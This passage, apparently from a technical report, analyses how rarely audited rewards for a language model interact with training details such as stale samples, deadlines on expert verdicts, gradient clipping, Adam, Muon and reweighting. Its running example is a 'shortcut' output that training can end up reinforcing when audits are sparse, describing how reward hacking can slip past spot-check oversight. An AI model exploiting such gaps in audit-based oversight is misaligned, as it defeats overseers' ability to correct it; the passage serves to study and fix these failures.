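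| Updates between copies | Rate 10⁻⁶ | Rate 5·10⁻⁷ | Rate 2·10⁻⁷ | Rate 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 64 | Stable | Stable |
| 16 | 32 | 64 | 160 | Stable |
| 32 | 32 | 64 | 160 | 320 |

Training was stable when the interval times the learning rate was at most 1.6·10⁻⁶, and it collapsed when the product was at least 3.2·10⁻⁶. The time to collapse depended only on the learning rate and equaled 3.2·10⁻⁵ divided by it. A lower rate can therefore postpone a collapse without preventing it. Several runs improved before they collapsed. Qwen3-8B, tested only with an interval of 16, took twice as long to collapse at each of the three higher rates.

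The agreement is exact partly because the researchers could detect a collapse only when the program copied the weights. Most settings also had only one run. But three runs of the larger Llama model at each rate with an interval of 32 gave the same times, and four runs at slightly lower rates stayed stable for about 1,400 updates.

If the rule held for an interval of 1,100 updates, the learning rate would have to be about 1.5·10⁻⁹, hundreds of times lower than the highest rate in the table, but nobody has tested the rule that far. The rule implies that the policy can move only a limited distance between copies, so an expert who takes ten times as long to give a verdict slows safe training about tenfold.

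Better corrections let training tolerate longer delays. *GAC* (2026) removes the part of the gradient that keeps pointing in the same direction because of old data. On Qwen3-8B, it scored 53.7% with a delay of 16 updates, against 53.8% without a delay, and it stayed stable at 32 updates, where plain GRPO collapsed. When He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with a delay of 128 updates, their group limit scored 59.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 55.4% for masking whole outputs with large ratios and 35.3% for plain GRPO. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses no ratios between the current and older policies, and its accuracy stayed between 46.3% and 46.6% as the interval between copies rose from 8 to 128 updates.

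At 26 seconds per update, 128 updates take about 56 minutes, so these results support delays of up to about an hour at that speed, but not a day. They also come from training in which a program scored every output, so they don't reflect the extra noise of rare audits.

The effective sample size tests more directly whether old outputs are still useful. When Li, Zhou and Lan trained Qwen3-1.7B on outputs from its initial weights, truncated ratios worked until the effective sample size fell below half the batch, at update 11. By update 30, the model had moved far from the one trained without a delay. Their remedy is to copy the current weights to the inference software when the effective sample size falls below half the batch. This keeps new outputs fresh, but it doesn't help with outputs that the expert is still judging.

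### Verdicts lost to a deadline

Some programs drop every sample older than a set limit, because old data can destabilize training. If experts take longer to judge hard cases, the remaining audits are no longer a random sample, even though the trainer chose at random which cases to audit.

Suppose the expert audits each output with probability p = 0.01. An easy output has a true value of 0.6, and its verdict always arrives on time. A hard output has a true value of 1, but half of its verdicts arrive after the deadline, and the program records those as zero.

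| Output | True value | Chance of audit and return | Average when dividing by 0.01 | Average when dividing by the chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Hard | 1 | 0.005 | 0.5 | 1 |

Dividing by the original p makes training favor the easy output. The expert still starts an audit with probability p = 0.01, but the program uses a verdict for only 0.5% of hard outputs. If q is the chance that an audited output's verdict arrives in time, the correct recorded reward is r/(p·q), which is 200 for the hard output.

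Late penalties cause a similar problem. If only a fifth of the verdicts on shortcuts arrive in time, the average penalty shrinks from −2 to −0.4. The shortcut is then worth 0.6, which is more than careful work is worth.

In existing training systems, answers to harder problems tend to arrive later. *DORA* (2026), which describes an asynchronous training system, compared fresh answers with answers one policy version old. The older answers were right 55.6% of the time and the fresh ones 58.9%, but the gap disappeared among problems of similar difficulty. Harder problems had longer answers, which were more likely to finish after an update. Li, Ling and colleagues found that dropping the oldest samples tends to remove harder problems. In their experiment, dropping these samples led to higher rewards late in training than synchronous training did, but lower accuracy on the test problems (39.2%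 against 41.1%).

Statisticians use the same repair in clinical trials, where patients may stop the assigned treatment before the trial ends. In *Using inverse probability of censoring weighting to estimate hypothetical estimands*, Xuan, Mt-Isa and colleagues (2025) explain that the model predicting who stays on treatment must be correct and include everything that affects both staying and the outcome. Every kind of patient must also have some chance of staying. Even then, very large weights can make the estimates noisy. In online advertising, a purchase may come days after a click. Yasui and Fujita (2020), in *A Feedback Shift Correction in Predicting Conversion Rates under Delayed Feedback*, found that weighting for late purchases improved predictions.

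For audits, the trainer knows p but has to estimate q, and the estimate must account for the verdict as well as the type of output. Suppose half the outputs of one type deserve 1 and half deserve −1, so their average is 0. If all the good verdicts return in time but half the bad ones are late, dividing by p alone gives an average of 0.25. Also dividing by the overall return rate of 75% raises the average to 0.33, which is even further from 0. The correct q is 1 for good verdicts and 0.5 for bad ones.

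The trainer can estimate these rates by recording every late verdict and its delay, even if the program no longer trains on it. But if verdicts of some kind never meet the deadline, q is zero for that kind and no weight can make up for the missing verdicts.

A trainer can avoid estimating q by waiting for every verdict, but truncating the probability ratio can then bring back the same bias. Ratios spread further from 1 as outputs age, so truncation removes more weight from the slow, hard cases. The trainer can prevent this difference by delaying every verdict as long as the slowest one, but then the outputs for easy cases are also old when the program learns from them.

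## Clipping the size of the gradient

Once the program has combined the rewards into a gradient, it usually checks the gradient's length before changing the parameters. If the length exceeds a threshold c, gradient norm clipping shortens the gradient to length c and keeps its direction:

clip(g) = g · min(1, c/‖g‖),

where ‖g‖ is the length, or norm, of g. PPO's cap depends on how far an output's probability has moved. This step depends only on how large the gradient is, so rare audits with large weights trigger it directly.

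### One sample or the whole batch

Some programs clip each sample's gradient and then average the clipped gradients. This is standard in privacy-preserving training, which limits how much any one person's data can influence the model. Language-model training usually averages the gradients first and then clips the average.

Suppose a batch of 512 outputs contains one shortcut that the expert audited with probability p = 0.001, so its recorded reward is −1,999. If its ∇log π has length 1, it contributes a vector of length 3.9 to the batch average. The other outputs contribute a vector of length 0.5, which improves an unrelated skill and is at a right angle to the penalty. The table shows what remains after clipping with c = 1.

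| Part of the gradient | No clipping | Each sample clipped | Batch average clipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audited shortcut | 3.9 | 0.002 | 0.99 |
| The other 511 outputs | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.13 |

Clipping each sample's gradient almost erases the penalty. Clipping the average gradient preserves the penalty's weight relative to the rest of its batch, but it gives the whole batch, including the other outputs, only a quarter of the weight it should have relative to other batches.

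### A rare penalty in one dimension

Now suppose that every output is a shortcut and ∇log π is always 1. At p = 0.01, an unaudited shortcut contributes +1 to the gradient, which makes shortcuts more likely, and an audited one contributes −199, which makes them less likely. The average is −1, as before.

If the program clips each sample at c = 1, the average becomes 0.99 − 0.01 = +0.98. For any c between 1 and 199, the average is 0.99 − 0.01·c, so its sign is wrong for every threshold below 99. Between 99 and 199, the sign is right but the correction is too weak.

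Clipping the batch average biases the gradient less when batches are large, because averaging combines the penalties with the rewards before clipping. The table gives the average clipped gradient for c = 1. The correct value is −1 in every case.

| Shortcuts in the batch | p = 0.01 | p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.98 | +1.00 |
| 32 | +0.45 | +0.94 |
| 128 | −0.29 | +0.76 |
| 512 | −0.65 | +0.20 |
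| 4,096 | −0.88 | −0.61 |

The sign changes at about 69 shortcuts per batch for p = 0.01 and 693 for p = 0.001, the same limits as for PPO's cap.

### When all rewards come from audits

In the audit-only case, a batch without an audit has a gradient of zero. If audits are rare enough, the gradient of every batch with an audit exceeds the threshold and produces a step of length c. Clipping then mostly equalizes the sizes of these steps, and it removes the factor 1/p for all audited outputs alike.

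Clipping also removes differences in the size of the verdict, so the ambitious solution from the earlier example again counts for 0.3 and the routine solution for 1. It removes differences in the length of ∇log π too, which matter because ∇log π is longer for unlikely outputs. Suppose a one-parameter policy gives one answer 80% of the time and another 20% of the time, and both deserve a verdict of 1. The value of ∇log π is +0.2 for the common answer and −0.8 for the rare one, so the average gradient is 0.8 · 0.2 − 0.2 · 0.8 = 0. If the program shortens every audited gradient to length c, the average per audit is 0.8·c − 0.2·c = 0.6·c, which makes the common answer more likely even though it is no better.

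### Symmetric and lopsided noise

Clipping doesn't always change a gradient's average direction. Chen, Wu and Hong (2020), in *Understanding Gradient Clipping in Private SGD*, show that the effect depends on the shape of the noise, the difference between a sampled gradient and the true one. If noise in any direction is as likely as equal noise in the opposite direction, the average clipped gradient never points against the true gradient. For a true gradient ∇f no longer than 3c/4, they prove that

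E[ ∇f · clip(g) ] ≥ ‖∇f‖² · P(‖noise‖ < c/4).

The probability on the right measures how much clipping can slow training. This probability can be zero, so symmetric noise can still stall training in places, but the noise does not reverse training.

Clipping can bias training when the noise is lopsided, as one of their examples shows. A program searches for the number closest to −3, −3 and 9 in squared distance, which is their mean, 1. At that point the three gradients are 4, 4 and −8, which cancel. Clipping each gradient at 1 changes them to 1, 1 and −1, which average 1/3, so training moves away from the right answer. It settles at −2.5, close to the two values of −3.

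Rare audits also produce lopsided noise. For the shortcut, the noise is +2 in 99% of samples and −198 in the rest. Chen and colleagues found that gradients became increasingly symmetric as they trained small image classifiers, which helps explain why clipping works well there. That finding doesn't apply to audits, because the sampling scheme makes their noise lopsided throughout training.

They also propose adding symmetric random noise before clipping to reduce the bias. If the added noise has standard deviation k and the original noise σ, the bias shrinks in proportion to σ²/k². For the shortcut, σ is 19.9, so k would have to be well above 20 to correct a gradient whose true size is 1.

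### The error that a constant threshold leaves

Koloskova, Hendrikx and Stich (2023), in *Revisiting Gradient Clipping*, calculated how close training can get to a solution with a constant threshold. They assume only a smooth objective and noise with variance at most σ². The size of the true gradient then falls to about

min(σ, σ²/c),

plus terms that vanish with smaller steps and longer training. No choice of step size removes this error in the worst case. Their proof uses a gradient that shifts by a large amount with a small probability and otherwise stays put, which is how a spot-checked reward behaves.

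The bound is pessimistic for any particular p. With σ = 19.9, it guarantees an error of at most 1 only when the threshold is about 400 or more, but in the example above the bias disappears at 199 because no push is larger than that. Koloskova and colleagues note that a threshold above the largest possible noise removes the bias. *Almost Sure Convergence Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Methods with Clipping* (2026) proves that, with bounded noise and a large enough threshold, the average clipped gradient still improves the objective. However, the largest possible audit noise grows as 1/p, so a smaller p requires a larger threshold.

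### The case for clipping

Without clipping, a single huge gradient can ruin a model. Theorists model this danger as heavy-tailed noise, in which the probability of a value above u falls only as fast as u^(−α). If the tail index α is between 1 and 2, the mean is finite but the variance is infinite. Zhang, Karimireddy and colleagues (*Why are Adaptive Methods Good for Attention Models?*, 2019) give evidence that such noise is one reason plain stochastic gradient descent does badly on the kind of network used in language models, and that clipping helps. Garg, Zhanson and colleagues (*On Proximal Policy Optimization's Heavy-tailed Gradients*, 2021) found heavy tails in PPO's gradients too. The tails grew heavier as the policy moved away from the one that produced the samples, and came mainly from probability ratios and advantages.

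Both parts of this case have critics. *High-Probability Guarantees for SGD under β-Heavy-Tailed Gradient Noise* (2026) reports that researchers still debate the shape of gradient noise in neural networks, and cites work rejecting power-law tails. Plain gradient descent also fails less often than researchers once thought. *Can SGD Handle Heavy-Tailed Noise?* (2025) proves that it converges without clipping under infinite variance, though by a slightly weaker measure. *Vanilla SGD with Momentum Survives Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) studies the version with momentum.

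*Weak-L^α Noise, Strong Guarantees* (Nekrasova, Sidorov and colleagues, 2026) gives convergence rates for clipped gradient descent on smooth convex problems, which have no false optima. With a constant threshold c, the error stops falling at a level proportional to 1/c^(α−1), and the paper constructs a rare two-valued noise that drives training steadily away from the optimum. If the threshold instead grows in proportion to K^(1/α), where K is the planned number of steps, the error falls as K^(−(α−1)/α), apart from logarithmic factors. For α = 1.5, a run ten times as long needs a threshold 4.6 times as high and has an error about 2.2 times as small. In the paper's simulations, the error plateaued with constant thresholds but kept falling for up to a million steps with a growing threshold.

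Symmetry also reduces the number of gradient samples needed here. *Bias-Variance Trade-off for Clipped Stochastic First-Order Methods* (He, 2025) assumes a smooth objective on a bounded region and clips each coordinate separately. The table shows how the number of samples needed grows as the target error ε shrinks, where ε is the gap to the best objective value for convex problems and the size of the gradient for others.

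| Problem | Finite variance | α = 1.5 | α = 1.5, nearly symmetric tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convex | ε^(−2) | ε^(−3) | ε^(−2.33) |
| Nonconvex | ε^(−4) | ε^(−5) | ε^(−4.33) |

### How the threshold should change with p

A higher threshold lowers the bias and lets more noise through. If the noise satisfies E[‖noise‖^α] ≤ A and the true gradient is no longer than c/2, Nekrasova and colleagues' bounds imply

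bias ≤ A/c^(α−1) and mean squared error ≤ 1.5·A·c^(2−α).

For audits the trade can be calculated exactly. Suppose full auditing would give an average penalty of M, so that the recorded penalty is M/p with probability p. If the program clips each sample at a threshold c below M/p, then

bias = M − p·c and variance ≈ p·c².

With a fixed c, the bias approaches M as p falls, so the penalty disappears. Keeping a fixed share of the penalty requires c to grow as 1/p. For example, to keep 90% of a penalty of 2, c must be 180 at p = 0.01 and 1,800 at p = 0.001.

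Some clipping can still pay off when there are very few audits. Averaged over N outputs, the squared error is (M − p·c)² + p·c²/N. It is smallest at

c = (M/p) · n/(n + 1),

where n = p·N is the expected number of audits. With one audit, the best threshold is half the recorded penalty. With nine it is 90%, and with more audits there is almost nothing to gain from clipping.

Suvorikova, Gladin and colleagues (2026) show this reversal in real data in *Clipped or Unclipped?*. They trained a small model to predict clicks on recommended items, weighting each record by the inverse of the probability that the logging system had shown the item. The largest weight was 12,500. They left the weights intact and clipped each gradient at 5, a threshold chosen on separate runs. They then measured the error that 95% of runs stayed below. With clipping, this error was 63% of its unclipped value at the run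 length used to choose the threshold, 79% after 4.2 million samples, and 189% after 33.6 million. The model had only 36 parameters, but the weights were the same kind as those for audits, so this evidence is more relevant here than most studies of clipping.

When a program clips the batch average, a single audit adds only M/(p·B) to the average for a batch of B outputs. The trainer can keep the same threshold if B grows in proportion to 1/p. Dividing all rewards by a constant has a similar effect. If the trainer divides them by 14, as suggested earlier, a threshold of 1 clips the same gradients that a threshold of 14 would have clipped before.

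### Thresholds in published recipes

A threshold of 1 is common, but how often clipping takes effect varies widely. *OPEN-1B* (2026), a report on training a small language model to predict text, used a threshold of 1.0 and had a median gradient norm of 0.129. Clipping took effect on 0.42% of the 80,957 steps, and on 0.16% of those after the initial warmup. *Apertus* (2025) trained models with 8 and 70 billion parameters using a threshold of 0.1, which clipped the gradient at almost every step, and reported no noticeable effect on later performance. In *RMNP* (2026), the gradient norm of a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with AdamW exceeded the threshold at every step.

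Reinforcement learning recipes have inherited these values. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) uses GRPO with batches of 512 and a clipping threshold of 1.0. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that gradient norms vary far more in reinforcement learning than in supervised training. As rules of thumb, it gives 1.0 as a typical threshold and 0.5 as a cautious choice early in training, and it advises a lower learning rate or a larger batch if clipping affects more than 20% of steps.

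Such a threshold is safer for audits when it is higher relative to the ordinary gradient norm. In *OPEN-1B* the threshold was nearly eight times the median norm. With that ratio in the one-dimensional example, a clipped correction can cancel nearly eight uncorrected batches, so the average has the right sign if at least one batch in eight contains an audit. If the threshold is low enough to clip every batch, as in *Apertus*, more than half the batches must contain an audit. Because AdamW rescales gradients, clipping every batch hardly changes its overall step size, but it still removes the differences in size between batches.

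Rules that target unusual gradients are riskier. *OPEN-1B* skipped five optimizer steps whenever the gradient norm exceeded 5, which happened twice. *ZClip* (2025) argues that a fixed threshold can't adjust to changes in the typical norm, and proposes an adaptive one. Either rule suits ordinary text prediction, where a sudden spike probably comes from a bad batch, but when audits are rare, the spike may come from the only batch that contains the expert's correction.

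## Adam and other adaptive optimizers

The optimizer turns the gradient into a change in the parameters. Plain gradient descent (or ascent, when the goal is a higher reward) multiplies the gradient by a learning rate. This is linear, so it preserves the average. Most language-model training instead uses Adam (Kingma and Ba, 2014) or AdamW, a variant that also shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. *Adam symmetry theorem* (Dereich, Do and colleagues, 2025) lists the optimizers used to train prominent language models. Every developer that disclosed one used a version of Adam, AdamW or a newer method called Muon. All three rescale the gradient nonlinearly.

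### Two running averages

For each parameter, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of its square. If g is the gradient at step t,

m_t = β₁·m_{t−1} + (1 − β₁)·g_t

v_t = β₂·v_{t−1} + (1 − β₂)·g_t².

The averages m_t and v_t both start at zero, so Adam corrects them by dividing by 1 − β₁^t and 1 − β₂^t, respectively. It then uses the corrected values to move the parameter by η·m_t/(√v_t + ε), where η is the learning rate and ε is a small constant, 10⁻⁸ by default.

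β₁ and β₂ set how quickly m and v discount old gradients. With the usual β₁ = 0.9, m covers roughly the last 10 steps. With Kingma and Ba's default of β₂ = 0.999, v covers roughly the last 1,000 steps. Developers of large language models often choose β₂ = 0.95, which shortens this to about 20.

In Adam, multiplying every gradient by a constant c multiplies both m and √v by c, so the step stays the same. In the audit-only case with the same p for every output, dividing by p therefore has no effect, even without adjusting the learning rate. Dividing all rewards by 14 has no effect either.

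This no longer holds if the loss contains a term that doesn't scale with the reward, such as a KL penalty, or if the gradients are so small that ε matters. *Do We Need Adam?* (Mukherjee, Yuan et al., 2026) describes a reinforcement learning run in which √v had a standard deviation across parameters of only 2.3·10⁻⁷. Gradients a hundred times smaller could bring √v below the default ε.

### One large gradient after a quiet period

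Suppose a parameter's gradient has been zero for a long time. One audit then produces a gradient G, and zeros follow again. After k more steps,

m = (1 − β₁)·β₁^k·G and √v = √(1 − β₂)·β₂^(k/2)·|G|.

The size of G cancels in the ratio, which leaves a step of

η · sign(G) · (1 − β₁)/√(1 − β₂) · (β₁/√β₂)^k.

These steps form a geometric series, so the parameter moves in total by

η · (1 − β₁) / ( √(1 − β₂) · (1 − β₁/√β₂) )

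in the direction of G. The table gives the distances for β₁ = 0.9.

| β₂ | First step | Total movement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 3.2 learning rates | 32 learning rates |
| 0.95 | 0.45 learning rates | 6 learning rates |

A verdict of 5 moves the parameter as far as a verdict of 1, whatever p is. The update also loses the gradient's direction, because every parameter with a nonzero gradient moves the same distance. Clipping the gradient before Adam makes no difference here, since G cancels.

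How much a verdict's size affects the step depends on the time between audits. With batches of 512 and p = 0.001, about two batches in five contain an audit. At β₂ = 0.999, v averages over about 400 batches with audits and changes slowly, so a larger verdict produces a larger step. At p = 0.00001, about one batch in 200 contains an audit, so the average covers about five audits at β₂ = 0.999 and usually none at β₂ = 0.95.

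### A counterexample with rare large gradients

In the mixed case, the gradient between audits isn't zero, and Adam can move in the wrong direction. Reddi, Kale and Kumar proved in *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (2018) that Adam can even converge to the worst available point.

"On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond" gives a simple example in which Adam adjusts a number x between −1 and 1. Every third step brings a push of size C toward −1, and the other two steps each bring a push of size 1 toward +1. Since C is greater than 2, the best choice is −1. The example uses no momentum (β₁ = 0) and sets β₂ to 1/(1 + C²), so the large push almost disappears from v, Adam's running average of squared gradients, within a step or two. If C is large, Adam divides the large push by about C, and x moves about one learning rate toward −1. The two small pushes then move it about 0.7 and 1.0 learning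 rates toward +1, so each cycle ends at +1, however large C is.

No trainer would choose such a small β₂, but Reddi and colleagues extend the result to any fixed β₁ and β₂ with β₁ < √β₂, which includes the usual settings. In the extended version, the large push comes once every C steps, where C must be large enough for the chosen β₁ and β₂.

They also prove a random version, which matches audits closely. The large push arrives with probability

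p = (1 + δ)/(C + 1),

and a push of size 1 in the other direction arrives otherwise. The average push is δ toward the right answer. Solving for C gives

C = (1 + δ)/p − 1,

so C grows in proportion to 1/p. With δ = 1 and p = 0.01, C is 199. These are the same pushes as in the gradient clipping example, +1 for an unaudited shortcut and −199 for an audited one.

The proof compares how fast the contributions of large and small pushes shrink as p falls. A large push has a probability of about 1/C, and Adam limits the resulting step to 1/√(1 − β₂) times the learning rate, so large pushes contribute an amount proportional to p to the average step, apart from a logarithmic factor due to momentum. The average of v is about (1 + δ)·C, so a typical small push moves x by an amount proportional to 1/√C, or √p. Since √p shrinks more slowly than p, the small pushes outweigh the large ones once audits are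 rare enough.

Reddi and colleagues tested Adam on gradients that were 1,010 with probability 0.01 and −10 otherwise. With β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.99, Adam moved to the wrong end of the allowed range. This is a harder case than the shortcut because the positive and negative gradients nearly canceled, averaging only 0.2.

### The shortcut over one cycle

Suppose the pushes repeat in a fixed cycle of 99 pushes of +1 toward the shortcut followed by one of −199. Plain gradient ascent would move by −100 times the learning rate per cycle. The table shows the calculated movement of Adam without momentum, in multiples of the learning rate, once the cycle has repeated many times.

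| β₂ | 99 unaudited shortcuts | One audited shortcut | Direction of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | +10.2 | −4.5 | Toward the shortcut |
| 0.999 | +5.0 | −9.7 | Away from the shortcut |

The penalty raises v, which shrinks the next steps, and they grow again as v decays. With β₂ = 0.95, the last push toward the shortcut moves the parameter about 12 times as far as the first. With β₂ = 0.999, Adam divides all the pushes by nearly the same number, so the difference is only 5%. Adding momentum with β₁ = 0.9 changes the totals to +4.4 and −4.8 without changing either sign.

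In this regular cycle, training moves away from the shortcut when β₂ is above about 0.975. Random audits require a higher value, about 0.99, because the steps that reinforce unaudited shortcuts are largest in the longest gaps between audits. More generally, training moves away from the shortcut if the average wait between penalties is shorter than about 1/(1 − β₂) steps, which is 1,000 steps at β₂ = 0.999 and 20 at β₂ = 0.95. When each step uses a whole batch, this wait is the number of steps between batches that contain a penalty.

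Even a high β₂ gives little protection early in training. If the first penalty arrives at step 100, each of the 99 earlier updates has moved the parameter by a full learning rate, and the penalty undoes only about 10 of them.

### Keeping the largest average

Reddi and colleagues propose a fix called AMSGrad. It divides by the square root of the largest value v has reached so far, instead of the current value, so steps can't grow again between penalties. Once that maximum stops rising, the update is linear in the gradient.

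In the cycle above with β₂ = 0.95, AMSGrad divides every push by about 45, so the total movement is −100/45, or about −2.2 learning rates, which is in the right direction. Reddi and colleagues prove that AMSGrad's average loss approaches that of the best fixed choice on convex problems with bounded gradients, if β₁ decreases over time. They also suggest raising β₂ during training, for example to 1 − 1/t at step t, which makes v the plain average of all squared gradients so far.

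Wang and Klabjan (2022), in *Divergence Results and Convergence of a Variance Reduced Version of Adam*, object that one large early gradient can set AMSGrad's divisor for the rest of training, so the step size no longer adapts. This is a drawback in ordinary training, but when audits are rare, a nearly constant divisor keeps the average update correct, and the trainer can raise the learning rate to compensate for the smaller steps. The updates made before the first penalty remain uncorrected.

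### Whether a higher β₂ is enough

*Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that trainers don't need to change Adam's update rule. Reddi and colleagues fix β₁ and β₂ and then choose a problem on which Adam fails to converge with those settings, whereas a trainer starts with a problem and can adjust the settings to it.

For a fixed problem, Zhang and colleagues prove that Adam converges if β₁ < √β₂ and β₂ exceeds a threshold of

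1 − O( (1 − β₁ⁿ)/n⁵ ),

where n is the number of batches in the dataset and O hides a constant that depends on the problem. Smaller batches mean a larger n and a higher threshold. They also construct problems on which Adam's parameters grow without limit when β₂ is too low.

The formula gives little help in choosing an exact β₂. With 100 batches, n⁵ is ten billion, and Zhang and colleagues don't claim that the fifth power is necessary. In the shortcut calculation, 1 − β₂ only has to be smaller than about p. The general advice to use a larger β₂ with smaller batches has better support. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier experiments on a language model with 1.2 billion parameters, in which the best β₂ was 0.999 for batches of 64 or 128, 0.99 for 512 or 1,024, and 0.95 for 2,048 or more. The model was trained to predict text, so these experiments did not involve rare large rewards.

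Adam converges only to a region around the solution if the gradients of individual batches remain noisy there. This region shrinks as β₂ approaches 1. Audits cause this kind of noise because the choice of outputs to audit stays random however good the policy is.

Dereich and colleagues show that the shape of the noise affects where Adam converges. They study the problem of finding the point with the smallest average squared distance to random data that take two possible values. As the learning rate falls toward zero, Adam reaches the right point for every batch size if and only if the data are symmetric, which for two different values means that each occurs half the time. A spot-checked reward also has two possible values for a given output, but one of them has the small probability p, so the reward is not symmetric.

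For a wider class of problems with a single, well-defined minimum, the remaining error is at most a multiple of (1 − β₂)/B, provided that the batch size B is large enough and Adam's parameters stay bounded. Raising β₂ from 0.95 to 0.999 cuts this bound by a factor of 50, and doubling the batch size halves it. Language-model training doesn't meet the assumption of a single minimum, so the bound is only a guide there.

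*On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited* (Heilman and Mohanty, 2026) gives counterexamples to Adam's convergence for every β₁ and β₂ below 1, without large gradients. The pushes repeat in a cycle of three: 2 + δ toward the right answer, then 1 and 1 toward the wrong one. If δ were zero, the pushes would cancel. But v is highest just after the largest push, so Adam shrinks that push slightly more than the other two and drifts the wrong way. A small enough positive δ doesn't reverse the drift. The paper also proves this result for pushes in random order, and proves the repeating-cycle version for AdamW and several other variants.

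These failures require the wrong answer to be only slightly worse than the right one. Without momentum, δ has to be below about 0.04 at β₂ = 0.95 and below about 0.0008 at β₂ = 0.999. Rare audits, by contrast, can reverse a large difference between the answers.

Larger batches don't always prevent failure either. Wang and Klabjan prove that even when each batch contains all but one of the training examples, Adam fails on some datasets from every starting point. They attribute the failure to the variance of the gradient and propose a version of Adam that reduces it by regularly computing the gradient over the full dataset. The equivalent for fresh outputs would be to audit all of them, which would defeat the purpose of auditing a sample.

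The negative results show that no fixed β₂ or batch size works for every problem. This is compatible with the positive results, which show that a trainer can reduce the error on a given problem by raising either one. Lowering p changes the problem, so a β₂ that worked when the expert audited 1% of outputs may fail at 0.01%, even if the expert's verdicts and the average reward stay the same.

### Muon

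Muon splits the momentum of each weight matrix into independent directions, each with its own strength, and sets all the strengths to 1. When the matrix is a single number, this leaves only the sign of the momentum, so Muon also fails on Heilman and Mohanty's cycle.

With β₁ = 0.9 in the 100-step shortcut cycle, the momentum is negative for 29 steps after the penalty and positive for the other 71, so Muon would move a net 42 learning rates toward the shortcut per cycle. Unlike Adam, Muon has no β₂ to raise. Increasing the penalty lengthens the negative period only logarithmically. This calculation covers a single parameter, and in a full matrix other gradients would also affect the result.

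*Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) proves that Muon can converge even if the noise has infinite variance. The proof requires suitable settings for Muon, whereas Heilman and Mohanty fix the settings first and then choose the problem.

Reinforcement learning experiments haven't shown whether Muon or AdamW is better overall. *When Does Muon Help Agentic Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that the better optimizer depended on the learning rate and the training algorithm. In one comparison on a 3-billion-parameter model, Muon learned earlier, but its average reward over the run was nearly the same as well-tuned AdamW's. In *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026), Muon's best learning rate for GRPO on a 1.2-billion-parameter model was twice AdamW's. Neither comparison is about rare large rewards.

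### Plain gradient descent in reinforcement learning

Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) avoids the bias because it has no divisor. People rarely train language models with SGD because it performs poorly when a model learns to predict text, but Mukherjee and colleagues found that it works much better in reinforcement learning.

Three models were trained on mathematics with GRPO and tested on six benchmarks, with limits of about 3,000 and 8,000 tokens per answer. SGD needed a much higher learning rate than AdamW. The table shows the average scores.

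| Model | AdamW, short limit | SGD, short limit | AdamW, long limit | SGD, long limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 55.6 | 55.8 | 69.5 | 70.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 46.0 | 48.6 | 58.2 | 56.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 29.2 | 29.4 | 27.6 | 29.6 |

Two of the benchmarks have only 30 problems each, so differences of a point or two mean little. On programming problems, the smaller Qwen model's first-attempt success rate averaged 8.7 percentage points higher with SGD than with AdamW. The two optimizers also performed similarly with PPO and in a longer run of 500 steps.

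Mukherjee and colleagues give two reasons why Adam's averages may matter less in reinforcement learning. √v varied about 22 times less between parameters than when the same model learned from written examples, so dividing by it had less effect. The momentum was also almost unaligned with the next gradient (cosine −0.007, compared with 0.997 when learning from examples).

In the mathematics runs, AdamW changed 8.7% of Qwen3-8B's parameters by more than 0.00001, while SGD changed 0.01%. For Qwen3-1.7B, the shares were 8.9% and 0.06%. Mukherjee and colleagues suspect that rounding erases many of SGD's small updates, while Adam's division makes them large enough to avoid being rounded away. Rounding is also nonlinear. If it erased the small updates toward a shortcut but kept the update from the rare penalty, training would discourage the shortcut more than full auditing would.

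The experiments rewarded every output automatically and did not test audits. To preserve the size of a rare verdict, a trainer would also have to drop GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation. SGD would then keep each audit's full weight and all of its noise. In the shortcut example at p = 0.001, a single audited output affects the update 1,999 times as strongly as an unaudited one, so the learning rate has to be low enough that this step does not damage the policy.

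## Weighting examples or repeating them in large networks

A trainer can show an audited output to the program many times and take smaller steps, instead of giving it one large weight. Importance weighting multiplies an example's loss by a number, while resampling draws the example more often.

Suppose one type of answer should make up a share a of the training data but makes up only a share f. Weighting multiplies its loss by a/f, while resampling draws it with probability a and leaves its loss alone. If the gradient for this type is g, the two methods contribute the same amount on average:

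weighting: f · (a/f) · g = a·g

resampling: a · g.

Weighting and resampling give different average squared gradients. Suppose a type of example has gradient g and makes up a fraction f of the data but should make up a fraction a. It contributes f·(a/f)²·g² = (a²/f)·g² to the average with weighting, and a·g² with resampling. If two types should each make up half the data but one makes up only 1%, and every gradient has length 1, the average squared gradient is 25.3 with weighting and 1 with resampling.

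Audited data need unequal weights when audit probabilities are unequal. In the earlier example, the expert audits long answers with probability 0.1 and short ones with probability 0.01, so each stored verdict on a short answer needs ten times the weight of one on a long answer. Resampling would instead draw it ten times as often. Neither method reduces the noise from the choice of outputs to audit, because weighting or repeating a verdict adds no new audits.

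### How weights can make a good solution unstable

The extra noise can change where training ends. *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients* (An, Ying and Zhu, 2020) illustrates this with one parameter, θ, and two groups of examples. The loss of the first group has a valley at θ = −1 and is flat above zero. The loss of the second group has a valley of the same shape at θ = 1 and is flat below zero. The second group makes up only 10% of the data but should make up 60%, so the best solution is θ = 1. Examples in the second group therefore get a weight of 6, and those in the first get 0.44.

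Suppose the learning rate is 0.5 and training starts at 1.1, close to the best solution. With weighting, each example from the second group multiplies θ's signed distance from 1 by 1 − 0.5·6 = −2, so θ lands on the other side of 1, twice as far away. Five such examples take it through 0.8, 1.4, 0.2 and 2.6 to −2.2. The second group has no gradient below zero, so θ then settles at −1, the worse solution. With resampling, each example from the second group halves the distance from 1, so θ stays near 1.

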